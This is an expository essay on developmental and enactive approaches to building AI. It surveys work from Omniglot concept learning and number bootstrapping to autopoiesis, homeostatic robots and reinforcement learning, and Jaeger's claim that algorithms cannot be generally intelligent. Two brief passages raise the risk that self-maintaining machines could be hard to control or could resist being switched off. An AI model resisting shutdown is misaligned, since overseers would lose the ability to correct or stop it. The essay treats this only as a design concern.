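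Frank suggests that children learn words faster as they grow because their memory and processing speed improve, and because they use the language they already know to work out new words. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" from one trip to the zoo. The study can't separate these causes, and because parents reported what their children said, some of the acceleration may come from better control of speech. If learning to learn is the main cause, a builder could try to reproduce it in a machine.

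### What Lake and colleagues would build in

*Building machines that learn and think like people* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) proposes learning to learn as one of several ingredients for a machine that learns from as little data as a person. Another is "start-up software", abilities that infants have early enough to help with everything they learn later. These include intuitive physics. Infants expect objects to be solid and to go on existing, so they can ignore most of the ways a scene might continue. They also include intuitive psychology, the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. A child who watches an expert play a new video game can assume that the expert has a goal, and so infer that whatever the character chases is probably good and whatever it avoids is probably bad.

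The machine would use these abilities to build causal models, which represent how things come about and not just which things occur together. It would also need compositionality, the ability to build new ideas from familiar parts. Someone who knows what "purple" and "ladder" mean can recognise a purple ladder without having seen one before.

The best-known evidence for this list is a handwriting experiment by Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum, published in 2015 as *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. A person or program saw one drawing of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character, drawn by someone else, among 20 from that alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

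Their program, Bayesian Program Learning, represents a character as a procedure for drawing it. The procedure sets the number of strokes, builds each stroke from a library of simple pen movements, and specifies how the strokes join. Given one image, the program searches for procedures that could have produced it and checks how well they account for each of the 20 candidates. The representation is causal, because it describes how a pen made the marks, and compositional, because characters share parts. The program also learned to learn, since it acquired its library of movements from 30 other alphabets.

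People chose wrongly 4.5% of the time and the program 3.3%. A standard image-recognition network was wrong 13.5% of the time, and a network designed to compare pairs of images was wrong 8% of the time. When judges tried to tell the program's drawings of a character from people's, they were right 52% of the time, which is close to guessing.

The program's designers gave it help that the networks lacked, by building in the knowledge that characters consist of strokes and by training it on recordings of pen movements as well as finished images. The result shows that the right built-in knowledge can replace a great deal of data in one narrow domain, but not how a machine would acquire such knowledge for itself.

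In a 2019 progress report, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum found that researchers had mostly given later networks easier versions of the test. One popular design, the prototypical network, still had an error rate of 13.7% under the original conditions. At least one network had beaten people, but only after training on more alphabets and on altered copies of the characters. Few researchers had attempted the other tasks that Bayesian Program Learning could do, such as inventing a new character in the style of an alphabet.

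### How a child might acquire a new concept

Bayesian Program Learning combines pen movements, so it can learn only what pen movements can express. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a similar problem about people. If they learn only by combining concepts they already have, they can never learn a fundamentally new one.

The psychologist Susan Carey answers Fodor in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) with a theory of conceptual bootstrapping. Her main example is number. Infants can keep track of three or four objects at once and roughly compare larger quantities, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. At about two, a child learns to recite "one, two, three, four" much as she would a rhyme. She gives one toy when asked for one, but grabs a handful when asked for three. Some months later she learns what "two" means, and then "three". Usually between the ages of three and four, she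 realises that each word in the list stands for one more object than the word before. She can then work out what "seven" means by counting.

In Carey's account, the list works as a placeholder. The child knows the order of the words before she knows what most of them mean, and this order gives her a structure that neither of her earlier abilities could provide.

Lance Rips and colleagues objected in 2006 that the first three numbers fit many rules. For example, the list might start again after ten, as the hours on a clock do after twelve. A child who picks the right rule must already favour it, so the theory seems to assume part of what it is meant to explain.

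In *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (2012), Steven Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman tested the idea with a program. They gave it operations on small sets, the memorised list, the ability to apply a rule repeatedly, and a prior that favours short rules. As it received more examples of number words, it passed through the same stages as a child and then switched to a general rule for counting. It could also learn a list that starts again from the beginning, if the examples supported one. The program shows that a machine can make the jump. But the counting rule was already one of the possible combinations of its operations, so Fodor could say that it had found a concept rather than created one.

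### Learning from the world and from people

Carey's child learns the list of number words from other people. Other people are also central to the programme for building AI that Stefik and Price (2023) propose in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*. They divide a machine's abilities into those it starts with, those it develops by interacting with the world, and those it acquires from others by watching, listening and reading. They expect this last kind to matter most in the long run, because there is too much to know for anyone to discover it alone.

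Their example of the difficulty is a toddler playing with blocks while his father carries an armful of presents to a closet. The boy gets up and opens the door. To do the same, a robot would have to recognise that the father wants to put the presents away, that he will drop some if he frees a hand, and that it could help.

As of 2023, no developmental project had fully passed what Stefik and Price call the Toddler Barrier, the level of a two-year-old who does not yet speak fluently. The Reading Barrier comes later, and a machine passes it when it can use written sources skilfully and sceptically. Stefik and Price want machines to reach it as people do, after dealing with people enough to know that some of what they say is false, whereas language models start with reading. Their complaint that such models are hard to instruct quickly became outdated, but a model still has no experience of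 its own to check its reading against.

The BabyLM Challenge tried a simple form of social learning in a 2025 track where a small model could learn from a larger one. The winning model wrote endings to stories, and a Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. Charpentier and colleagues report that the winner averaged 37.6 and the baseline 37.3, and conclude that this kind of teaching is not yet as effective as ordinary training on text. But a score is a poor substitute for a parent's help, as Turing noted when he asked for a language in which to instruct his machine.

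Stefik and Price say a builder can evolve the starting abilities, write them by hand or copy them, but they don't give the builder a way to find the right ones.

### A design with three systems

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose a method for finding a childlike starting point and a design for the machine that would grow from it. They argue that current systems do not really learn by themselves. Engineers collect the data, choose the training methods and decide when to move from one stage to the next. Once a model is in use, its weights stay fixed until engineers train it again. In the proposed design, the machine would take over most of this work.

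System A learns by observation. Six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost much of their ability to distinguish monkey faces. Training a language model to predict the next word is an artificial version of this. Learning by observation works well with large amounts of data, but it gives the learner no way to choose what to look at next, and it makes it hard to tell causes from coincidences.

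System B learns by action, as reinforcement learning does. Children learn to walk by rolling, crawling and falling until something works, not by copying adults. This kind of learning can discover new solutions, but it takes a huge number of attempts. A humanoid robot with 200 joints that could each only bend or straighten would have 2^200 possible postures, or about 10^60.

Each system can make the other's work easier. System A can reduce a camera image to a few useful facts and supply a world model that lets System B test an action without carrying it out. System A's prediction errors can also serve as a reward for exploring, because they are largest where there is most to learn. System B can turn the head or pick up an object to get better data for System A.

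A child who wants to open a jar has to alternate between watching and trying. She watches her father twist the lid, works out which of her own movements would have the same effect, tries them, fails, and watches again. Many roboticists guide the robot's movements by remote control so that it doesn't have to work out which movements to make, but this limits how many skills they can teach it.

System M connects and disconnects the other parts in response to simple signals, such as a large prediction error, a low battery or a face looking towards the machine. It does not process images or movements itself. To imitate sleep, for example, it would cut off the sensors and motors and feed stored memories into Systems A and B. Soar does something similar when it reaches an impasse and starts to deliberate, but System M would also control what the machine learns from and when.

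System M's rules stay fixed throughout the machine's life, although the design is modelled on people, who learn new ways of learning at school. Dupoux and colleagues argue that a machine with a fixed controller can do this too, because the controller can direct attention to a teacher, and the lesson can then change Systems A and B.

### One life, one data point

The three systems can't start from nothing, because each depends on the others. System A needs the data that System B's actions produce, System B needs System A's description of the world, and System M needs reliable signals from both. Animals are born with a nervous system that evolution has already shaped. Dupoux and colleagues would imitate this with an optimisation on two levels, which in slightly simplified notation is

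φ* = arg min(φ) L(A₀ … Aₙ, B₀ … Bₙ)

where A₀, B₀, M = Init(φ)

and Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁ = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, Env)

φ is a set of numbers that plays the part of a genome. Init turns it into a newborn machine with starting versions of Systems A and B and a fixed System M. Env is the environment. At each step of the machine's life, Update changes Systems A and B in response to what happens there, under the control of System M. This is the inner level, which corresponds to growing up. L measures how badly the machine did over its whole life, and the outer level, which corresponds to evolution, looks for the φ that makes L as small as possible.

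The outer level learns very slowly because a whole life gives it only one data point. Systems A and B can learn from every one of the millions of observations a machine may make as it grows up, but the outer level compares ways of starting a life, and it gets one value of L for each start it tries. The first few days aren't enough to evaluate a start, since a machine that seems slow at first may do better in the end.

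Dupoux and colleagues expect the method to need millions of simulated lives. If each life lasts two years and the simulator runs a thousand times faster than real time, one life takes about 17.5 hours. Running a million lives on 10,000 simulators would then take 73 days, and this would only find a good start for a two-year-old. The simulator would also have to be realistic enough for the lessons to carry over to the real world, and added realism usually makes a simulator slower.

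No one has built the whole proposed system, but parts of it work separately. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, learned a model of Go and used it to plan its moves. Dupoux and colleagues think that fully autonomous learning across a broad range of tasks is probably decades away. That estimate is their judgement, and it could change if someone found a way to run the outer level with less computation. They also warn that such machines could be hard to control.

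People would still have to write L and design the environments, so the outer level, like Russell and Subramanian's search for the best program, gives no weight to situations that nobody thought of. Dupoux and colleagues suggest making the environments steadily more varied and unpredictable, which should reduce the problem but would not remove it. The design is modelled on how animals grow, but its standard of success comes from the tradition of optimisation.

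### General faculties or innate knowledge

Researchers who accept the developmental approach still disagree about what a newborn machine should contain. Nativists would give it knowledge of particular subjects, such as objects, minds or grammar. Buckner defends what he calls moderate empiricism, the view that a mind starts with general faculties, such as memory, attention and imagination, but no innate theories or concepts. Memory, for example, can store the position of a ball or the sound of a voice, whereas an innate theory of objects would specify that the ball still exists when it rolls behind a chair.

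The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent nativist, sums up the options in a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for algorithms, *r* for the formats in which a mind represents things, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. Marcus says that empiricists set *r* and *k* to zero, reduce *a* to almost nothing and leave the rest to *e*. Buckner replies that a fair test must allow empiricists a richer set of faculties. Lake and colleagues take no side on whether their start-up software is innate, because an ability that appears early is useful wherever it came from. Buckner says that programmers usually write this software into such models by hand.

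Grammar is the classic case for innate knowledge. To turn "the man who is tall is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, to get "is the man who is tall happy?" A child who moved the first "is" would say "is the man who tall is happy?" Both rules work for short sentences like "the man is happy", and children rarely hear the longer sentences that would show which is right. The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded that children must have an innate bias towards rules that depend on a sentence's structure.

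Bazin and colleagues disagree with researchers who think that language models have refuted Chomsky by learning grammar without any such bias. Models trained on a child's amount of data tend to follow rules about word order, and only models trained on vastly more text do consistently well. They add that these failures do not prove Chomsky right, because a different general learner might succeed, particularly if it could see and act as well as read.

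The evidence on intuitive physics is more favourable to Buckner. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta, including Dupoux and LeCun, published *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They trained a network to fill in missing parts of ordinary videos by predicting an abstract description of each part instead of its exact pixels. They then showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. The network's prediction error was usually larger for the impossible clip, much as infants look longer at events that surprise them. Nobody had programmed the network with a theory of objects, yet it did better than chance even when trained on only a week's worth of video. Later that year, some of the same researchers released a harder test with more complex scenes, on which most models scored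 near chance and people were almost perfect.

Networks can also learn compositionality through practice. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni trained an ordinary network on a long series of small invented languages. In such a language, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "repeat three times", so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. The network learned to combine the words of a new language about as well as people did.

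The network had no special machinery for combining words, but Lake and Baroni designed every practice language so that combining them was the way to succeed. In effect, they moved the knowledge from the program into the training. A contest between nativist and empiricist machines, like the one Buckner proposes, would have to count what the designers put into the training as well as what they built into the machine before it.

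## What do enactive and autopoietic approaches ask of a machine?

The developmental projects copy the way people learn, but a designer still decides what counts as doing well. The enactive approach treats cognition as an agent's active, embodied engagement with its surroundings, and its biological branch traces the agent's goals to its constant need to keep itself going. Even a single cell falls apart unless it keeps working, so some events are good or bad for it, whatever an observer prefers. Supporters of the enactive approach think the developmental projects leave this out.

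### How a cell makes itself

Beer explains in *A Factory that Makes Itself* that most scientific definitions of life list either the molecules and reactions that make up living things or what living things typically do, such as growing, reproducing and responding to stimuli. In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela instead based a definition on how the parts of a living thing produce one another. They called this organisation autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making".

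Their standard example is a cell. Its metabolism, a network of chemical reactions, produces the molecules that keep the reactions going and those that form the cell's membrane. The membrane stops the molecules from drifting apart, which would end the reactions. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, use a definition by Varela with two conditions. The parts of an autopoietic system must continuously regenerate the network that produces them, and they must make the system a distinct unit in its surroundings. A car factory fails the first condition because it makes cars rather than regenerating itself.

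A chemical explosion fails the second condition because its reactions produce more of whatever drives them but don't build a boundary. McMullin (2000), in *Some remarks on autocatalysis and autopoiesis*, roughly characterises autopoiesis as "collective autocatalysis plus spatial individuation", meaning that a group of chemicals speeds up its own production and keeps itself separate from its surroundings.

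### The 1974 simulation and its missing rule

Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe illustrated the idea with a computer simulation in *Autopoiesis* (1974). Its world is a flat grid on which particles move about at random. There are three kinds of particle, called substrate, catalyst and link, and three reactions:

substrate + substrate + catalyst → link + catalyst

link + link → two bonded links

link → substrate + substrate

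In the first reaction, two substrate particles near the catalyst combine into a link. In the second, links join into chains, since each link can bond with at most two others. In the third, a link breaks down at random into substrate. Substrate can pass through a chain, but links and catalysts cannot.

The simulation starts with one catalyst in a grid full of substrate. The catalyst turns nearby substrate into links, which bond into chains, and sometimes a chain closes into a ring around the catalyst. The ring works like a membrane, letting substrate in but keeping links from leaving, so the catalyst can keep making new links inside it. When a link in the ring breaks down, a loose link from inside can drift into the gap and close it. In the published run, a ring formed within the first six steps and repaired a break between steps 44 and 47.

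More than twenty years later, the computer scientist Barry McMullin set out to rebuild the simulation. McMullin (1997), in *Computational Autopoiesis*, reports several significant discrepancies in the original account. Varela let him study old, unpublished program code, which contained a rule that no description of the model had mentioned. The rule prevents a loose link next to a chain from bonding with other loose links. Without it, the links inside the ring soon bond to one another and can no longer move to fill a gap. McMullin and Varela (1997) call the rule critical to the model's autopoietic behaviour, and use the episode to argue that researchers should publish their complete code.

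The rebuilt model still shows that a boundary can form and repair itself when every particle follows simple local rules. But the repair depends on a rule that someone had to choose. The ring also needs a catalyst that nothing in the simulation makes, whereas a real cell makes its own enzymes. If someone removed the catalyst, the ring would decay and never return.

### Why self-production needs adaptivity

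A system is either autopoietic or it isn't. Froese and Ziemke point out that this gives the system only the crudest standard of good and bad, by which any event that isn't fatal is good. By that standard, a ring with a gap through which the catalyst is about to escape is doing as well as an intact one. A fatal event can't matter to the system either, because afterwards the system no longer exists. Autopoiesis alone therefore can't explain how an organism could be hungry, or move from a poor situation to a better one.

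The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed a second property, adaptivity, in 2005. An adaptive system can tell, when it gets close to the limits of what it can survive, whether it is heading towards a limit or away from it, and can act accordingly. Suppose a cell can live at temperatures between 5 and 45 degrees. A cell that is merely robust does nothing about its temperature and dies if it leaves this range. An adaptive cell swims somewhere cooler if it is at 43 degrees and warming, but can carry on as before if it is at 43 degrees and cooling.

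Froese and Ziemke explain that the cell only has to monitor its own effort to do this, and doesn't need an accurate picture of its surroundings. If it has to pump out acid faster than usual to stay in balance, for example, its situation is getting worse, and the extra pumping measures how much worse.

Enactive researchers use the term sense-making for the way an agent evaluates what it encounters by how it affects the agent's survival. The usual example is a bacterium in sugar water. It swims straight for a moment, tumbles into a random new direction, and swims on. It tumbles less often when the sugar is getting more concentrated, so it drifts towards the richest part. A chemist can describe the sugar without mentioning bacteria, but the sugar is food only for an organism that can metabolize it.

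Experiments by the biochemist Julius Adler in 1969 weaken the example, because they showed that the bacterium *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it can't use and ignores some that it can. Its receptors respond to particular molecules, whether or not they benefit the cell. Evolution selected those receptors, so the bacterium follows a standard it did not work out for itself, much as a machine follows its designer's. A defender can reply that a bacterium that only chased useless chemicals would die, while most machines face no such risk. But that difference lies in what happens after a failure rather than in how the bacterium evaluates its situation.

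### Perceiving by moving

A second strand of enactive research studies perception through sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which an agent's movements change what it senses. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) gives the example that moving the eyes to the left shifts everything in view to the right. Turning the head changes the timing and loudness of a sound at each ear, which helps a listener locate it. A hand moving across cloth feels vibrations that depend on the texture and the hand's speed. The philosopher Alva Noë and the psychologist Kevin O'Regan argue that perceiving consists in mastering such patterns, so an agent that could never move would have no such patterns to master.

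A robot can learn sensorimotor contingencies without making or repairing itself, so the sensorimotor strand requires much less of a builder than the biological one. Froese and Ziemke think it requires too little. Noë and O'Regan describe perception as a skill, but Froese and Ziemke think exercising a skill requires an agent with intentions, which a theory of movement and sensation doesn't account for.

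### Why a robot body is not enough

Froese and Ziemke turn the biological theory into two design principles. The autonomy principle requires that a system be able to generate its own identity at some level of description. The adaptivity principle requires that it be able to regulate its interactions with its surroundings to stay within the limits of its viability.

The first principle doesn't require a machine made of living cells. Varela generalised autopoiesis into a notion of autonomy that covers any network of processes that depend on one another and together form a recognisable unit. He applied it to the nervous system, the immune system and societies.

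The enactive requirement excludes ordinary robots. A robot with sensors and motors has a feedback loop, since its actions affect what it senses next, but a homing torpedo has one too. Froese and Ziemke draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who observed that a feedback machine still exists when it is switched off, while an organism exists only as long as it keeps going. A cell, for example, is dead once its reactions stop. They conclude that nothing is at stake for the robot, so any goals it appears to have belong to its designer.

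Froese and Ziemke think that giving the robot a signal labelled "hunger" would not change this, because the label has a meaning only for the people who read it. They discuss an imaginary robot that has to keep moving around a table without falling off. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, who proposed the example, count this robot as cognitive because its movements satisfy the requirement. Froese and Ziemke suggest adding a second requirement, that it stay on one half of the table. By the same definition, the robot would then stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, although crossing makes no difference to the robot.

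EcoBot-II is a harder case because it is a real robot that runs on electricity its microbial fuel cells make from raw biomass. But the microbes do the metabolising, and the robot doesn't use the energy to produce its own parts. Froese and Ziemke agree with its builders that it is a partnership between a robot and microbes rather than a robot with a metabolism.

Froese and Ziemke's argument depends on the claim that only something that could cease to exist, and works to prevent this, has goals of its own. They acknowledge that this does not follow from strict logic, and ask readers to judge it by how well it fits the rest of the theory. Someone who thinks an agent has its own goal if that goal reliably guides what it does has no reason to accept the claim. They also leave open whether a computer simulation of a self-producing system would produce itself too, while the biologist Johannes Jaeger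 defends the stronger view that organisms do something no algorithm can.

Froese and Ziemke also want better scientific models of natural minds, so their argument has little to do with performance. They accept that the missing property may not matter to an engineer. For example, a hospital would be satisfied with a robot that delivered every meal on time, whether or not the robot cared about it.

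Proponents expect one practical benefit, greater robustness. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees but can't repair its own broken wire. An autopoietic system also maintains the parts that do the maintaining, so it could in principle recover from damage to them too.

Froese and Ziemke argue that nobody can design a self-producing agent directly, because the designer would then be the one producing it. Artificial evolution doesn't solve the problem either, because someone has to specify the members of the population it selects from. That leaves designing an environment in which an agent forms by itself, which Froese and Ziemke call the hard problem of enactive AI. The 1974 simulation did this on a tiny scale. Its programmers specified the particles and the ring assembled itself, but the ring could do nothing except persist.

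### The robot with swapped sensors

The second principle is easier to meet if the designer may choose the limits. Di Paolo had already built such a model in 2000, described in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*. A simulated robot with a light sensor on each side had to approach lights that appeared one after another in random places. A small network of artificial neurons controlled its movements.

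The neurons were homeostatic, meaning that they tended to keep their own activity within limits. As long as a neuron's firing rate stayed within a certain range, its incoming connections stayed the same. If the rate left this range, a rule changed those connections until the rate returned. An evolutionary algorithm selected robots that both approached the lights and kept their neurons within range.

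Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors. A robot that turned towards the brighter side now turned away from the light. In most cases this also drove neurons out of their range, so their connections began to change. After a long period of failure, the robots adapted and approached the lights again. They also eventually recovered from drastic changes to the strength of their sensors and motors. Froese and Ziemke stress that the robots had not encountered any of these disruptions while evolving.

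People can make a similar recovery. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* (2010) describes the model as a minimal replication of an experiment that the psychologist James Taylor published in 1962, in which a person adapted to spectacles that distorted his vision.

An ideal rational agent could work out that someone had swapped its sensors only if its designer had included that possibility among its hypotheses. Di Paolo's robot had no list of hypotheses and no rule about sensors. It kept changing its connections while its neurons were out of range and stopped when they were back within it. This is a simple way to cope with unforeseen changes, but it is slow, and a robot near a flight of stairs might not survive long enough to adapt.

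The recovery also depended on a chance link that evolution had made between stable neurons and successful behaviour. Froese and Ziemke point out that a robot's neurons could equally well settle down while it still behaved badly, for example by circling in the dark. Later work has reduced this problem, but they think no one can remove it completely as long as the limits come from outside. In a living cell, by contrast, the variables that must stay within limits are the ones that keep the cell alive.

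A robot can also adapt without changing its connections. Froese and Ziemke describe a simulated robot with fixed connections, by Eduardo Izquierdo and Inman Harvey, that learned whether food lay in the warmer or the colder direction, and learned the opposite when the conditions changed. Its slowest neuron apparently stored which kind of environment the robot was in. But evolution had selected this robot for that task, while Di Paolo's robots faced a situation new to them.

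### Machines that look after themselves

Later researchers have given machines needs without waiting for a solution to the hard problem. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio propose making robots vulnerable on purpose. Engineers usually try to protect a robot with a hard shell. Man and Damasio would build it from soft materials with sensors throughout, so that it could detect strain and damage and learn to keep itself in good condition. They hoped this would give the robot something like feelings, and with them a reason to care about the results of its actions. The paper does not report a working robot.

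In *Need is All You Need* (2022), they and Hartmut Neven tested a related idea in software. They trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. What a network recognised could affect the network itself, by raising or lowering the rate at which its neurons learned, so correct recognition helped it regulate its own condition. The researchers then kept changing which label went with which kind of image. The self-regulating networks adapted to these changes better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

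The result shows that vulnerability need not make a learner worse and can make it more flexible. But an engineer who knew that labels would keep changing could also adjust the learning rate directly, without referring to needs. Because the researchers decided how each image would affect the network, Froese and Ziemke could compare that decision to their own rule about the two halves of the table.

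Homeostatic reinforcement learning goes further by deriving the whole reward from the state of the agent's body. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin introduced it in 2014. Each bodily variable h, such as energy or water, has an ideal value h*. In a simple version, the agent's drive D is its distance from the ideal state, and its reward r is the amount by which an action reduces that distance:

D = √((h₁* − h₁)² + (h₂* − h₂)² + …)

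r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an agent is 3 units short of energy and 4 units short of water. Its drive is √(9 + 16), or 5. A drink that supplies 4 units of water reduces the drive to 3, so the agent gets a reward of 2. A second identical drink leaves the agent with 4 units too many and raises the drive back to 5, so the reward is −2. The reward for drinking depends on how thirsty the agent is. This gives the agent degrees of better and worse, which self-production lacks.

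Keramati and Gutkin also prove that seeking reward and staying healthy amount to the same thing for such an agent, provided that later rewards count for less. If D₀ is the drive at the start and γ is the discount factor, the total reward is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it can increase the total only by keeping its later drives small. If γ were 1, the drives between the first state and the last would cancel out, and the agent would have no reason to avoid a long period of thirst that was eventually relieved.

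The theory explains some puzzling animal behaviour. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. Rats that repeatedly receive alcohol after the same cue learn to raise their temperature at the cue, before the alcohol has any effect. This moves them away from the ideal temperature at first but prevents a larger deviation later.

The early models were small. Naoto Yoshida and colleagues (2024) combined the method with deep neural networks in *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis*. Their simulated agents learned to behave differently according to their internal state, in one case using camera-like images as input. The reduction in drive worked best of the rewards they compared.

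Homeostatic reinforcement learning provides adaptivity using standard learning methods. It doesn't provide autonomy in Froese and Ziemke's sense, because the designer chooses the variables the agent regulates and their ideal values, and the agent doesn't produce its own body. This lack of autonomy may be an advantage for a builder, since a machine that works to keep itself running could resist being switched off.

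### What reinforcement learning meets and lacks

Rafiee and Sutton assess how close reinforcement learning in general comes to the enactive view by comparing existing methods with four enactive ideas: experience, the inseparability of action and perception, autonomy, and embodiment. Their answer is mixed, although Sutton, as a founder of reinforcement learning, has an interest in a favourable one.

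Reinforcement learning best meets the requirement for experience, because the agent gathers its own data by acting, whereas most machine learning uses data that people have collected. It also meets part of the requirement for autonomy, because the agent can judge its own behaviour over time. For example, a robot may have to reach a charger on the other side of a wall. A simple controller that checks only its distance from the charger may get stuck against the wall, because every way round begins by taking it further away. A reinforcement learner can discover that the detour eventually leads to the charger.

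But the agent does not set the standard it judges itself by. People write the reward function, so Rafiee and Sutton conclude that full autonomy in the enactive sense remains unrealised. They mention attempts to reduce this dependence, such as rewarding an agent for improving its own predictions, though someone still has to choose that reward. They find that reinforcement learning also falls short on the other two ideas. Most systems still treat perception as a stage before action, and most treat the body as a device for carrying out decisions, although the body's shape affects what an agent can perceive.

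Rafiee and Sutton are harsher about other kinds of AI. They borrow an example from Mariel Goddu, Noë and Evan Thompson, in which a system that has watched many videos of traffic lights may predict that yellow follows green and red follows yellow. If the light breaks, the system has no other option, because it has never learned how to stop the traffic or trigger a crossing signal. Rafiee and Sutton therefore regard predicting and acting as different in kind.

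The contrast is probably too sharp. Videos of streets also show people pressing crossing buttons and police officers directing traffic, so a system can learn something about intervening by watching others do it. Experiments would have to show how much. Rafiee and Sutton also describe language models as imitators of human text that need outside signals to evaluate their work. That describes the first stage of training, but reinforcement learning usually follows, with the same strengths and the same externally written rewards that they find in reinforcement learning elsewhere.

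A more basic difficulty, which they admit, is that they have not specified how to measure the four ideas. They don't know what would count as greater inseparability of action and perception, or which tests would distinguish skilful engagement from repeating a pattern. They ask whether self-maintenance in a machine would mean keeping its battery charged, its hardware intact or its skills up to date, and whether a software agent with digital tools has a body.

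A builder would need answers to these questions, because different answers lead to different machines. If keeping a battery charged is enough, robot vacuum cleaners that return to their docks have met the requirement for years, but hardly any existing machine comes close if it has to repair its own hardware. Until someone chooses a definition, no experiment can show whether enactive machines perform better than others.

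### Is the world its own best model?

One enactive idea, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks put as "the world is its own best model", does lead to a testable claim. In the 1980s Brooks built robots that moved around successfully by reacting directly to their sensors, without an internal map. Froese and Ziemke note that such a robot avoids the frame problem because it has no stored picture that could go out of date. Rafiee and Sutton also argue that no internal model could capture everything about the world, and they connect this argument with the big world hypothesis.

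This is good advice about facts that a robot can easily check, such as whether a door is open. But the robot can't tell just by looking what would happen if it pushed the door, so an agent that has to choose between actions needs some other source of information about their results.

The theorem in *General agents contain world models* shows how accurate this information must be in a capable agent. Jonathan Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that its rules never change. The agent can always see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent can pursue any goal made up of at most n steps, and that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Someone who knew only how the agent responds to different goals could then estimate the probability P that a given action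 leads from one state to another. The error would be no greater than

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a sticky door opens on half of all pushes, so P is 0.5. If an agent always acts optimally (δ = 0) and can handle goals of 51 steps, we can infer this probability from its behaviour to within 0.1. If it can handle goals of 5,001 steps, the error is at most 0.01. If an agent has only half the best possible chance of success on goals of 51 steps, the error is at most about 0.14.

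In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. It can aim for the door to open at most three times in ten pushes, or for it to open more than three times, and its first action shows which it has chosen. An agent that acts as if the door opens half the time will choose the second goal. The questioner then raises the number from three until the agent switches, and the switching point gives an estimate of P. An agent that chose badly would fail too often to satisfy the proof's assumptions.

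Assuming that the agent can see everything favours Brooks, because it can then consult the world at every moment. Even so, it needs a model if its goals are long and varied. The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals, and Richens and colleagues show that these need not contain a model. Brooks's early robots were close to being such agents, since they mostly wandered and avoided obstacles.

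The theorem also does not specify the model's form. The information could be spread throughout a network's weights, with nothing that resembles a map. Knowledge of how the view changes when the eyes move is the same general kind of information, so the result is compatible with the view that perception depends on mastering sensorimotor contingencies. It conflicts only with the stronger view that an agent could be generally capable without any internal model.

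The real world violates most of the theorem's assumptions. It changes, parts of it are hidden, and some mistakes are irreversible, so the theorem does not establish how accurate a robot's model of a hospital would have to be. A robot there would have good reason both to learn a model and to keep checking it against what it sees. Rafiee and Sutton allow for both, because they include learned world models among the methods that capture part of the link between action and perception.

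## Can organisms do anything that no algorithm can?

The biologist Johannes Jaeger thinks that general intelligence requires a system that really produces itself, and that a simulated organism would not do so. If he is right, neither copying the human mind in software nor approximating an ideal rational agent will produce general intelligence.

### Jaeger's three contrasts

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) adopts a list of seven abilities that make up general intelligence. He accepts that formal rules can capture reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. He thinks no algorithm can do the other four: use common sense, set its own goals, deal with ambiguous or ill-defined situations, and find new ways to represent what it knows. He uses "algorithm" to mean any precisely defined procedure that a computer could carry out, even one that makes random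 choices or never ends.

He bases this on three contrasts between organisms and programs, starting with self-manufacture, or autopoiesis. A cell constantly makes the parts that keep it alive, so it has a goal that nobody gave it. A program's goals come from the people who write its code, choose its data and define success.

Organisms are also embodied differently from computers. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one computer can run many programs, but a cell has no such division. Its DNA specifies the enzymes that read and copy the DNA, so a comparable program would have to build its own processor. Those enzymes work only after they fold into the right shape, which depends on chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains.

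Finally, organisms live in a large world, where they have to work out what their problems are from scarce and often misleading information. Jaeger places programs in a small world that contains only their code, their data and the computer they run on. Every problem in that world is already precisely defined.

His argument can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. A generally intelligent system sets its own goals and works out for itself what its problems are.
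2. Only a system that makes itself can do this.
3. No computer program makes itself.
4. Therefore, no computer program is generally intelligent.

Jaeger accepts that a program can simulate self-production, though he expects every such simulation to leave something out. He calls general intelligence "extremely unlikely" in the current kind of AI, and predicts that if anyone ever creates it, it will come from a biological laboratory.

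Embodiment adds less to the argument than it seems to. Jaeger points out that people must design a robot's sensors, whereas an organism grows its own. But a deaf person with a cochlear implant hears through a device that engineers designed, and nobody concludes that the voices she hears mean nothing to her. Jaeger could answer that she is a living being with her own goals, but then the argument depends on her goals rather than on who made the sensor.

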